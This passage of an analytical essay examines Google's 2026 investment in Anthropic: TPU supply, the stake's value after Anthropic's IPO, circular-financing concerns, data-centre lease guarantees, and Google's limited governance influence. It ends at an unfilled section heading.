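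Data centres developed by other companies can add capacity sooner. 智通财经 named five in the United States that will run TPUs for Anthropic, and reported that the projects had sold more than $15 billion of bonds to investors in nine months. Google guarantees the lease payments, but most of these buildings would probably not have gone to Gemini if Anthropic weren't using them.

Outside data centres help with power and space, but they don't give Google any more memory chips. The TPUs inside them come from the same manufacturer as Google's other TPUs and need the same kinds of memory. Pichai has named both memory and power as constraints in 2026.

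Google has been trying to ease the shortage by building more capacity. In July Alphabet sharply raised its planned capital spending for the year and acknowledged that this would put short-term pressure on profits. Its shares fell more than 3% after hours, 财联社 reported. Alphabet's third-quarter filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. Since Alphabet is willing to commit that much, factories, power and construction time probably limit it more than money does.

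Withholding TPUs would also have done less damage to Claude than critics tend to assume. Anthropic says it manages its different chips as "a single, fungible pool", so it can move work from one kind to another. Its heavy spending on short-term computing in the third quarter shows that it could find replacements if it paid enough. Losing Google's chips would have hurt much more in the spring, when Anthropic was already limiting its customers.

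If Google had refused to supply Anthropic, Claude would have been more expensive and sometimes harder to get. Some customers would have switched to Gemini and others to OpenAI, while many would have stayed with Claude on another company's chips. Google would have gained only from the customers who switched to Gemini, and it would have lost Anthropic's rent and some of its fees.

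## What Google's shares in Anthropic are worth

Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $200 billion in early December 2026, roughly six times what it had paid for them. The stake has been an excellent investment, though most of the profit comes from shares Google bought before 2026. It is less convincing as a hedge against Gemini falling behind, because it is small compared with Alphabet, its value could fall along with other AI shares, and Google can't yet sell most of it.

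### From $350 billion to a public listing

Google bought its April shares at a reported valuation of $350 billion. On 28 May Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). In November Anthropic set an IPO price range of $70 to $78 a share.

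The IPO looked doubtful for a few days after AI shares fell sharply on 5 November. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported the next day that some investors doubted Anthropic could begin its roadshow, the meetings where a company pitches its shares, in time to list that month. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi cut the odds of an IPO in 2026 from nearly 90% to under 60%, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* (2026).

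Anthropic went ahead on schedule, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but closed at $88.91 the day after. On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within twenty minutes of the market opening, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

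The headline valuations overstate what an investor gained, because part of each increase was cash raised by selling new shares. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fourfold between the April deal and the IPO, but its share price only a little more than tripled.

### The first $10 billion

The Series H round gives a rough price for the Series G-2 shares that Google bought in April. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Series H investors paid $589.0095 a share, which equals $58.90 after Anthropic's ten-for-one split in September. The round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money, which implies about 15.3 billion shares after the split.

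If Google and Amazon paid the February price for their G-2 shares, Anthropic was worth about $395 billion after both had invested, or about $26 for each of its 15.3 billion shares. If the $350 billion valuation at which Google bought included the cash Anthropic had raised in February, the price was about $24 a share.

Google's $10 billion bought about 385 million shares at $26 each. The table shows what those shares, and Google's whole holding, were worth at later prices. The figures for the whole holding build on a Reuters calculation, reported by Ehsan (2026) in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, that it would be worth $139 billion at $78 a share.

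| Price per share | When it applied | April's $10 billion | Google's whole holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 | Series H, May 2026 | $23 billion | $97 billion |
| $70 | Bottom of the IPO range | $27 billion | $125 billion |
| $78 | Top of the IPO range | $30 billion | $139 billion |
| $83 | IPO price, 18 November | $32 billion | $147 billion |
| $88.91 | Close on 20 November | $34 billion | $157 billion |
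| $114.44 | Morning of 4 December | $44 billion | $203 billion |

From the second row down, the whole holding includes the shares Google bought at the IPO price.

Google's April investment had therefore more than doubled on paper within five weeks of the announcement. By December it was worth more than four times what Google paid.

### Which purchases made the profit

Google has invested $33.3 billion in Anthropic, according to Reuters, including about $10 billion at the IPO. The $23 billion that Lichtenberg reported must therefore exclude the IPO purchase. Google also almost certainly supplied the unattributed $10 billion in the Series H round, because the sums don't add up without it. Bloomberg reported in May that Google put several billion dollars into that round under its earlier commitment.

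Google's profit on each purchase depends heavily on when it bought the shares. These are estimates at the IPO price, assuming Google paid the same price as other Series H investors.

| Google's purchase | Cost | Shares | Value at $83 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | $3.3 billion | 1.09 billion | $91 billion | $88 billion |
| Series G-2, April | $10 billion | 385 million | $32 billion | $22 billion |
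| Series H, May | $10 billion | 170 million | $14 billion | $4 billion |
| IPO, November | $10 billion | 120 million | $10 billion | None |

About three-quarters of the profit came from the $3.3 billion Google invested before 2026, in shares it would have owned even without the April deal. By the IPO, Google had gained about $26 billion on the $30 billion it has paid under that deal, nearly all of it on the first $10 billion.

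This is still an excellent return for eight months, and the higher offers from venture capital firms suggest Google had reason to expect a profit. But the return is weak evidence of why Google invested. An investor who only wanted a profit would have tried to fix the price of the later shares in advance, whereas Google seems to have agreed to pay whatever other investors were paying. That makes more sense if Google also wanted Anthropic to have the money, or if it expected the shares to keep rising and wanted to be sure of getting some.

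### Why 13.4% of $1.5 trillion is the wrong sum

Multiplying Google's 13.4% stake by Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation gives $201 billion, over a third more than the stake was worth at the IPO price. The two numbers are based on different counts of Anthropic's shares.

The 13.4% is Google's share of the stock outstanding after the IPO, as Zinner reported from the final prospectus. The stock outstanding totals about 13.2 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion valuation requires about 18 billion shares, so it must also include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon alone is due another 1.56 billion when its remaining notes convert, according to Ehsan. Google owns about 10% of Anthropic if all 18 billion shares are counted.

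Nolan made a similar calculation in June, multiplying 14% by $965 billion to get $135 billion. Based on the number of shares Google held then, its stake appears to have been worth about $97 billion.

### Profit without cash

When an investment rises in value, Alphabet reports the increase, called a fair-value gain, as profit even if it sells nothing. If Google's shares in Anthropic rise from $100 billion to $150 billion during a quarter, Alphabet's profit before tax rises by $50 billion, but it has no more cash to spend on data centres. If the shares then fall back to $100 billion, it reports a $50 billion loss, again with no change in its cash.

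Alphabet reported private holdings worth $124.3 billion at 30 June 2026 and about $77 billion of unrealised gains on such holdings for the second quarter, according to 网易科技's *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. With SpaceX and other investments, the quarter's total gain was close to $100 billion.

Alphabet did not name Anthropic when it reported these gains. Cape Fear Advisors searched its 2026 filings and found only a reference to "a private company", which Alphabet credited with most of the gains. Bloomberg cited an unnamed person who said that Alphabet's Anthropic stake accounted for most of the $124.3 billion. The Chinese headline instead gave the whole sum as the value of that stake.

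The unnamed person, not the headline, was probably right. At the Series H price, Google's shares would have made up about 78% of the total, leaving about $27 billion for everything else Alphabet held. It is still unclear how much of the $77 billion gain came from Anthropic.

In the third quarter Alphabet reported an $8.7 billion loss on its equity investments, but its Anthropic shares probably did not cause it. Under US accounting rules, a company can leave private shares at their last known price until someone trades similar ones. Amazon does this with its Anthropic preferred shares and adjusted their value by only $39 million that quarter. If Alphabet uses the same method, it had little reason to change the value of its Anthropic shares. Its stake in SpaceX, which had been trading publicly since June, is a more likely source of the loss.

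Private valuations also depend a lot on who makes them. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Part of this $15.7 billion gap may come from accounting rules, since a company's estimate of its own debt reflects its own credit risk.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, Alphabet has a market price for valuing its stake. If the shares end the year at $114, Alphabet could report a gain of around $95 billion for the fourth quarter. That would be more than twice its operating profit in the third quarter, and it would reflect very little of how Alphabet's own businesses were doing.

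### Would the shares make up for losses at Gemini?

Google's stake in Anthropic is a hedge against Gemini losing customers only if Anthropic wins those customers and its shares rise. If OpenAI takes customers from both companies, Google loses on both Gemini and its Anthropic shares. This may partly explain Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

The stake is also small compared with what Google might need to protect. At $78 a share, it was about 3.9% of Alphabet's market value, according to Ehsan, which implies that Alphabet was worth about $3.6 trillion. If investors decided that Gemini had lost for good and Alphabet's shares fell by 10%, the company would lose about $360 billion in market value. Anthropic's shares would have to rise from $114 to more than $300 for Google to make that back. A fall of this size is plausible, because Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in one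 evening in October, though not necessarily because of Gemini.

The hedge works better for smaller losses. If weak Gemini sales cost Alphabet $50 billion in value, Anthropic's shares would need to rise by about 25% to cover the loss. They rose by more than that between the IPO and early December.

Using the larger count of Anthropic's shares, Google recovers about $10 billion, rather than $13 billion, of every $100 billion in value that moves from Gemini to Claude, unless investors value the same customers more highly at Anthropic. The stake does better if Anthropic grows mainly by finding new customers, but in that case Gemini may not be losing much. The stake is a good investment, but it is a weak hedge because it pays best when Google has little to recover.

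### When AI shares fall together

Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell by 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

One cause was investors' worry after the US midterm elections that the new Congress and local governments would restrict the building of data centres. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could affect about 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, 字母榜 reported.

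Anthropic was private for most of this period, so no share price shows how much value it would have lost. Its second day of trading, 20 November, gives some idea. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Anthropic fell by 8.5% that day and Nvidia by 14%. Anthropic's shares dropped again on the morning of 4 December, when dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026) described renewed worries about AI.

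But Anthropic's shares have also risen while others fell. On 25 November, during a run of seven daily gains, they closed higher as AI infrastructure stocks kept sliding (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*), possibly because Anthropic buys computing, so bad news for the companies that sell it is not always bad for Anthropic. Two and a half weeks of trading is far too short to establish a pattern, especially just after an IPO, when prices are volatile.

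Alphabet held up fairly well on 5 November, falling only 2.2% while an index of chip companies fell 12.3%. Its other businesses, above all Search, protect it from a fall in AI shares much better than an AI investment could. The Anthropic stake would probably add to its losses in such a fall. If Anthropic's shares fell by half from $114, Google would lose about $100 billion on paper. That is almost 3% of Alphabet's value in November, a significant loss but one it could easily survive.

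### When Google can sell

Google can't quickly sell most of these shares. Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after an IPO when they may not sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Ehsan reports that most of Anthropic's earlier investors face lock-ups of up to 180 days, ending around mid-May 2027. Certain holders of more than 0.5% of the company face lock-ups of up to 365 days. Google owns about twenty times that much, so the longer limit may well apply to it.

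Anthropic's employees got better terms. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

The shares Google bought at the IPO price have no lock-up, but they make up only about 7% of its holding. They are also restricted securities, so Google can resell them only if Anthropic registers them with the regulator or an exemption applies. The usual exemption requires a holding period of at least six months, so Google may have to wait until May to sell these shares too.

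Google's lack of votes should not reduce the price much when it does sell, since an unrelated buyer would generally get voting shares.

The size of the holding is a bigger problem. Google owns about 1.77 billion shares, while Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion to the public in the largest IPO in history. If Google sold even a quarter of its shares in a few weeks, other investors would probably notice and the price would fall. They might also wonder whether Google, as one of Anthropic's main suppliers, knew something they didn't. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, which should make large sales somewhat easier. Google would still need months or years to sell the whole stake at close to the market price.

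## Whether the money is circular, and who loses if demand falls

Critics of the April deal say that Google is partly paying itself, because Anthropic can use Google's investment to rent Google's chips. So far this is true of only a small part of the money. Up to the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid nearly all of its bills, and most of its investors' money was still in the bank. The larger risk is in the years ahead, because Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, and some of its suppliers are lending it money or guaranteeing its rent.

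### Following one dollar

Circular financing can flatter a supplier's results because accountants treat the dollar going out differently from the dollar coming back.

Suppose Google pays Anthropic a dollar for new shares. Google has exchanged cash for another asset, so its profit doesn't change. Anthropic then spends the dollar renting TPUs, and Google Cloud records a dollar of revenue as it delivers the computing. At Google Cloud's average margin in the third quarter, the computing costs it about 64 cents, and it reports 36 cents of operating profit. Google now has its dollar back, minus the 64 cents, and still owns the shares.

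In effect, Google has bought a dollar of shares with computing that cost it 64 cents. If it had given Anthropic the computing for free, it would have reported no revenue and a loss of 64 cents. If the shares later become worthless, Alphabet will report that loss under "other income", and Google Cloud's past sales will not change.

Anthropic's computing expenses were fairly small relative to Google Cloud's revenue in the first half of 2026. Its computing and infrastructure expenses for those six months were $8.95 billion across all suppliers, while Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter alone, according to StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026). Even if Anthropic had rented everything from Google, most of Google Cloud's sales would have come from other customers.

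### The critics' case and how to test it

Axios complained about the "AI financing circle" on the day Anthropic announced the deal. By July, critics were more worried about credit. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, argued that companies were financing the AI build-out by "moving risk off the books rather than putting money down". In November, the business writer Markus Brinsa (2026) made a related argument in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, writing that guarantees look like insurance until AI revenue arrives late, and then "start to look like ownership".

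Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Car makers lend to buyers, which works because most buyers have wages, but such financing works badly when the customer has no other income. In the late 1990s the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new telecoms companies to buy its products, and it lost much of the money when they failed.

The useful test is therefore whether Anthropic's outside customers pay it enough to cover its bills.

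### Who paid Anthropic's bills in 2026

The quarterly results that Rijo took from the prospectus and its first amendment show how much of Anthropic's operating expenses its revenue covered.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per $100 of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | $74 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | +$974 million | $109 |
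| Third | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | −$567 million | $97 |

The third-quarter loss came mainly from expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash donation-matching charges. Without the donation charges, revenue would again have been about $109 for every $100 of expenses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects to replace the short-term computing as cheaper long-term capacity comes online.

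Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but this is a poor measure of whether customers cover its costs, because most of the loss came from convertible notes. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it owes the lenders become more valuable, and it has to record the increase as an expense.

Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. He also reported that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%. If competition keeps pushing prices down, Anthropic will have to sell much more computing to earn the same revenue.

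Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Claude themselves, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own suppliers. The research firm Sacra reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, or about $13.4 billion. Even if the five largest customers were all suppliers, which is very unlikely, they provided only 21%, or about $3.6 billion. Some of the other customers are probably young AI companies that also depend on investors' money, so some circularity may remain.

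By this test, Anthropic was close to paying its own way in 2026.

### Customers' money and suppliers' money

Depending on the period measured, Anthropic's customers may now pay it more than its suppliers invest in it, which would be a simple reply to the critics.

In the third quarter, Anthropic received more from customers than from its suppliers' investments. Customers paid $17.0 billion, and neither Google nor Amazon is known to have bought new shares. The same is probably true of the first nine months of 2026, but only narrowly. Revenue was $33.2 billion, while Google invested about $20 billion and Amazon about $10 billion. Nvidia had also agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and if it paid much of this in 2026, the suppliers put in more than customers did.

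The reply does not hold over Anthropic's whole history. Anthropic's revenue from the start of 2025 to September 2026 was about $38 billion, and earlier years would add little. By then Google had invested about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, which together exceed that revenue. Amazon's figure includes the $8.0 billion of notes that Cape Fear Advisors found in its accounts. In November, Google and six other technology companies invested another $26 billion.

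It is more useful to ask how much of its investors' money Anthropic has used than to compare the two sums, because a company can have high revenue and still use up its investors' cash. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. So since its founding it had spent only about $10 billion more than it took in from customers, and that money came from all its investors, not just its suppliers.

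This is the best evidence against the simple version of the circular-money criticism. Google's $10 billion cannot have inflated Google Cloud's sales by much if most of it was still in Anthropic's accounts.

But money can be useful without being spent. A landlord or chip supplier is more willing to sign a long contract with a company that has $131 billion than with one that has $10 billion. The investments helped Anthropic promise to spend far more than it could have on its revenue alone.

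### The $895.4 billion

Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments covers purchases and leases, including some that it signed after 30 September 2026 and some that have not begun. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

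About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is in contracts that a party has the right to end or that start only if certain conditions are met. The remaining $682 billion or so is in contracts that are harder to exit. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed sums.

A right to cancel does not always protect Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described an early version of the SpaceX contract, which either company could end. Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX if demand for AI fell, but SpaceX could also take back its chips if demand rose and rent them to someone else for more.

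The commitments to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing. To keep to that proportion, it would need revenue averaging about $190 billion a year, almost three times its third-quarter pace. Growth of about 11% a quarter would be enough, compared with 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would reach nearly $400 billion by the end of 2030, about as much as all of Alphabet's in 2025.

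Google's investment looks small next to these sums. Its first $10 billion would cover about seven months of the average minimum that Anthropic owes Google Cloud. Even if Anthropic spent the whole $40 billion on Google Cloud, it would need another $81 billion from elsewhere to meet the total minimum. Google's investment alone cannot sustain Anthropic, so Google needs Anthropic's customers to keep paying or others to keep lending.

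### How Google guarantees the rent

A data centre developer usually borrows most of the cost of a building and repays the loan out of the rent. Lenders therefore want a tenant that will still be paying in ten or fifteen years. Anthropic and Fluidstack, which runs some of Anthropic's sites, are both young companies, so Google backs them with the credit of its parent, Alphabet, one of the safest borrowers in the world.

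In a typical deal, the developer signs a long lease with the tenant, and Google promises to pay if the tenant stops. The developer shows both contracts to its lenders, who charge less interest because they now rely mainly on Google. Google pays nothing at this stage. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that some of the guarantees also cover the power bill.

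If the tenant defaults, Google must make the payments, but it can take over the lease and either use the building itself or find another tenant. Alphabet (2026) also disclosed that it can end a guarantee by making a termination payment under certain conditions or after a set period.

Dina, citing The Information, put the guarantees at $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025. They reached $16.9 billion by December and $43.8 billion by the end of June 2026, almost seven times the September figure. Sean reports that they were $48.0 billion by 30 September 2026, and that Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion in guarantees it had not yet signed. These figures are the most Google could have to pay, and they fall as tenants pay their rent.

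Not all of Alphabet's guarantees are for Anthropic. At least $10.0 billion of the unsigned guarantees is for Crux AI, a computing company that Alphabet partly owns. Fluidstack is the tenant in many of the buildings that Anthropic uses, but Alphabet does not name the tenants its guarantees cover.

Developers or their lenders have disclosed some of the deals. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reported that banks led by Morgan Stanley would lend $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's lease. In November Google agreed to support TeraWulf's project in Kentucky, where Anthropic is the tenant. The lease should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion over twenty years. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said Google's support had improved the borrowing terms available to TeraWulf, according to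 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Brinsa found that, under the Kentucky agreement, Google can't withdraw its guarantee of a lease during the first six years if TPUs account for at least half of the electrical capacity set aside for Anthropic's machines there. This protects the lenders while the site mainly uses TPUs, but Google might be able to withdraw if Anthropic filled most of it with Nvidia chips. The condition is strong evidence that Google gives these guarantees at least partly to sell TPUs.

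Dina's complaint about moving risk off the books is about half right. On 30 June Alphabet's balance sheet showed a liability of only $815 million for guarantees with a maximum exposure of $43.8 billion, or 1.9% of the maximum. But Alphabet also discloses the maximum in the notes to its accounts. Six months earlier the liability was 0.4% of the maximum. The percentage may have risen because Alphabet thought the newer guarantees were riskier, or because the market had become more nervous about AI tenants in general.

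### Chips that investors own

The guarantees pay for buildings. Anthropic also needs someone to buy the chips that go inside, and investors have supplied much of that money.

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the first large deal, for the older leasing company with about $35 billion of debt. That company uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay its lenders. The company, not Anthropic, owes the debt, and the aim was to keep it off Anthropic's balance sheet, as Augment reported in June.

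Augment described $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The A notes are senior, so their holders are repaid before the B holders. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the senior holders' loss if the chips turn out to be worth less than expected. This matters because AI chips age faster than collateral such as an office building, which a lender can usually find a use for ten years later. Five-year-old chips may not be worth the electricity needed to run them.

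The news site Forkast wrote in August that this kind of debt had reached $71 billion, and mentioned a planned $36 billion deal on the same model. The $71 billion probably includes the planned deal, since that deal and the first one add up to about that amount. By October, Blackstone and several banks had announced the $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment. If that purchase replaced the planned deal, the total is close to $100 billion.

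Google is not known to guarantee any of this debt. It earns money from the chips' design and leaves most of the credit risk to Broadcom and the lenders. Outside investors supplied the cash that bought these TPUs, which weakens the claim that the money is circular. Those investors could still be wrong about Anthropic, but they are not suppliers trying to increase their own sales.

### Rent that Anthropic pays with notes

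Broadcom's loan of up to $42 billion is much closer to being purely circular. Rijo reports that Broadcom provides no cash under the agreement. Instead, Anthropic can pay part of each quarter's equipment rent with notes, which are promises to pay later.

The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the debt alone for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. The rate is 13% for notes it issues while in breach of certain terms, and the same debt would then grow to $1.90 billion. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion and waited five years at 9%, it would owe about $66 billion.

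This is expensive for a company with more than $100 billion in cash, so Anthropic has little reason to use the notes while business is good. They would be most useful after a fall in revenue, when cash is short and other lenders would charge even more. The $42 billion would let Anthropic postpone about a quarter of the rent due to Broadcom over the five-year lease.

### If Anthropic's demand falls short

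Suppose Anthropic's revenue halves to $8.5 billion a quarter in January 2027 and stays there. A drop this severe would require something like a much better and cheaper rival, or businesses deciding that AI agents are not worth what they cost.

If demand falls, Anthropic's shareholders lose first, within days. Amazon and Google would own over a quarter of the company between them (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*), so other shareholders would bear most of this loss. They include investors who bought on the first day of trading, when the shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

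SpaceX would lose next, because Anthropic can cancel their contracts quickly. If most of the payments were due before 2031, cancelling would cut Anthropic's bill through 2030 by roughly $100 billion, to about $350 billion.

Anthropic could then keep paying its computing bills until around the start of 2031. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. If it cut all other spending to $3 billion a quarter, it would have about $360 billion for computing bills by the end of 2030, including its remaining revenue. Broadcom's notes could make the money last longer.

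These calculations are rough because they assume that Anthropic borrows nothing more and gets no relief from its suppliers. They show that investors who bought its shares in 2026 have paid for a large cushion. If demand fell, their money would go to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and the landlords for four years, while customers used much less computing than Anthropic was paying for.

If Anthropic stopped paying, the landlords would turn to Google for payment. The companies that own the leased chips would have to find new users for the chips or sell them. Holders of the B notes would take the first losses, and Broadcom would have to cover some of the losses on the senior notes. Broadcom would also be left holding any notes it had accepted as rent.

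Google could lose money in four ways at once. The estimates below assume that Anthropic defaults at the start of 2031, that all $48.0 billion of the signed guarantees cover its buildings, and that tenants have already paid a quarter of the rent. They also assume that Google can rent out the buildings and its own TPUs again for half the old price.

| Google's position | What is at stake | Possible loss |
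|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Shares that cost $33.3 billion and were worth about $203 billion in December 2026 | $33 billion of Google's own money, and about $170 billion of paper profit |
| Creditor | Unpaid cloud bills, and up to $10 billion if Anthropic has drawn the remaining facility | About $4 billion for one unpaid quarter, or $14 billion with the facility |
| Guarantor | About $36 billion of remaining rent | $18 billion |
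| Supplier | About $43 billion of minimum payments due from 2031 to July 2033 | $21 billion |

The facility is the part Google is least likely to lose. Anthropic would have trouble meeting its revenue targets after such a fall in demand, so Google would probably not have to provide the money, and the offer expires in December 2030. The money would be at risk only if Anthropic had drawn it before the fall and some of it was still a loan.

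Without the paper profit and the facility, the losses come to about $76 billion over several years. Alphabet could afford this, since its businesses brought in $127.1 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate is too high in that it includes some guarantees for other companies, but it also leaves out most of the guarantees that Alphabet had promised but not yet signed.

Google might also try to avoid these losses by reducing Anthropic's minimum payments, delaying its bills or lending it more money before it defaulted. Each step might be sensible on its own, but a supplier that keeps helping a customer it has financed could end up taking on most of the customer's financial risk.

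The half-price assumption matters most. If Anthropic failed because Gemini or OpenAI had beaten it, companies would still want computing. In 2026 Google was so short of capacity that it rented some from SpaceX. In a similar shortage, it could use Anthropic's buildings for Gemini and rent the TPUs to other customers at close to full price. Its guarantees might then cost it almost nothing.

If Anthropic failed because businesses wanted far less AI from anyone, Google would have trouble finding tenants at any price and would have too much capacity of its own. By the end of September, Alphabet had signed another $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and energy. Its capital spending had exceeded the cash from its businesses by about $4.8 billion over nine months. The guarantees are therefore likely to cost Google most when Gemini, Google Cloud and the Anthropic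 shares are all doing badly.

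## How much influence Google has over Anthropic

Google has almost no formal control over Anthropic. Its shares carry no general vote, and it does not choose the directors. Its influence comes from supplying chips, though Anthropic has other large suppliers. About 40% of the computing that Anthropic has committed to or expects to buy involves Google's chips, called TPUs, including those it leases from other companies. Anthropic therefore depends more on Google's technology than on Google's cloud.

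### Shares without votes

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Google's Class N shares carry a vote only where the law requires one, and the law seldom does. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular. Google and Amazon probably own most of the Class N shares, so together they could probably block an attempt to weaken those shares. They could not use this vote to choose a director or stop a product.

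The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court documents, that Google also had no board seat and no board observer, who would attend meetings without voting. There is no sign that the April 2026 deal changed this. A seat would be legally awkward because US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competitors.

Google's rights to information about Anthropic are less clear. Rijo reports that the exhibits to the prospectus include an investors' rights agreement. Private companies often use these agreements to promise large investors regular financial statements, and the promise usually ends when the company goes public. Google also learns about Anthropic by doing business with it. In a passage quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that selling through cloud marketplaces gives their owners "visibility into our pricing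 and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 rescue of Apple. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares in Apple, whose computers competed with Microsoft's software.

Because Google's shares are non-voting, the public also learns less about its ties to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal shareholders and related persons by their voting shares, so the sections meant to show such ties leave out its dealings with Google. The contracts appear elsewhere in the prospectus, but a reader has to piece them together. Alphabet's filings don't name Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its partners and found only four in which both sides named each other. None of the four was with Google.

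### The 14.99% cap

Google's agreement with Anthropic caps Google's stake at 14.99%, and Amazon's agreement caps Amazon's at 12%. Each investor can waive its own cap, according to Zinner, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic. They mainly help the investors stay below a threshold they have some reason not to cross.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in its guidance that it may examine a shareholding of 15% or more for signs of influence. Neither Google nor Anthropic has explained the choice of 14.99%, but it seems intended to stay below a regulatory threshold such as the CMA's.

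Google can still provide money beyond the cap. Any part of the IPO purchase above the cap would have become a loan, as with the financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO, even though Lichtenberg reports that it chose not to waive its 12% cap. The cap probably applies to a larger share count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not issued. That count is about 18 billion, or about 16.5 billion without the roughly 1.5 billion shares Amazon would get by converting its remaining notes. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 11.8% of the 16.5 billion, just under the cap.

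By the same count, Google owns about 10.7%, well below its 14.99% limit. Even using the smaller share count, which puts its stake at 13.4%, Google could buy about 250 million new shares before reaching the limit. The $10 billion left in its financing facility would buy about 87 million shares at the early December price. The limit would restrict that purchase only if Anthropic's share price fell below about $41.

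### The founders and the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders control its general shareholder votes through a company that holds a single Class F share. That share has 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. The Class A shareholders, including everyone who bought at the IPO, have the other 49.9%. Even if Google's shares carried votes, the founders could outvote Google and every other shareholder combined.

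This gives the founders far more power than their own shares would. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its own class of shares, although one of those seats needs an additional approval, Zinner reports. Anthropic set up the trust to keep the company to its public purpose. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise.

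The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Google has no part in filling them. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold a separate class of stock that votes only on certain matters. He also expects the trust to control Anthropic once enough founders have left. Google would still have no vote in that case.

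### What Google could do as a supplier

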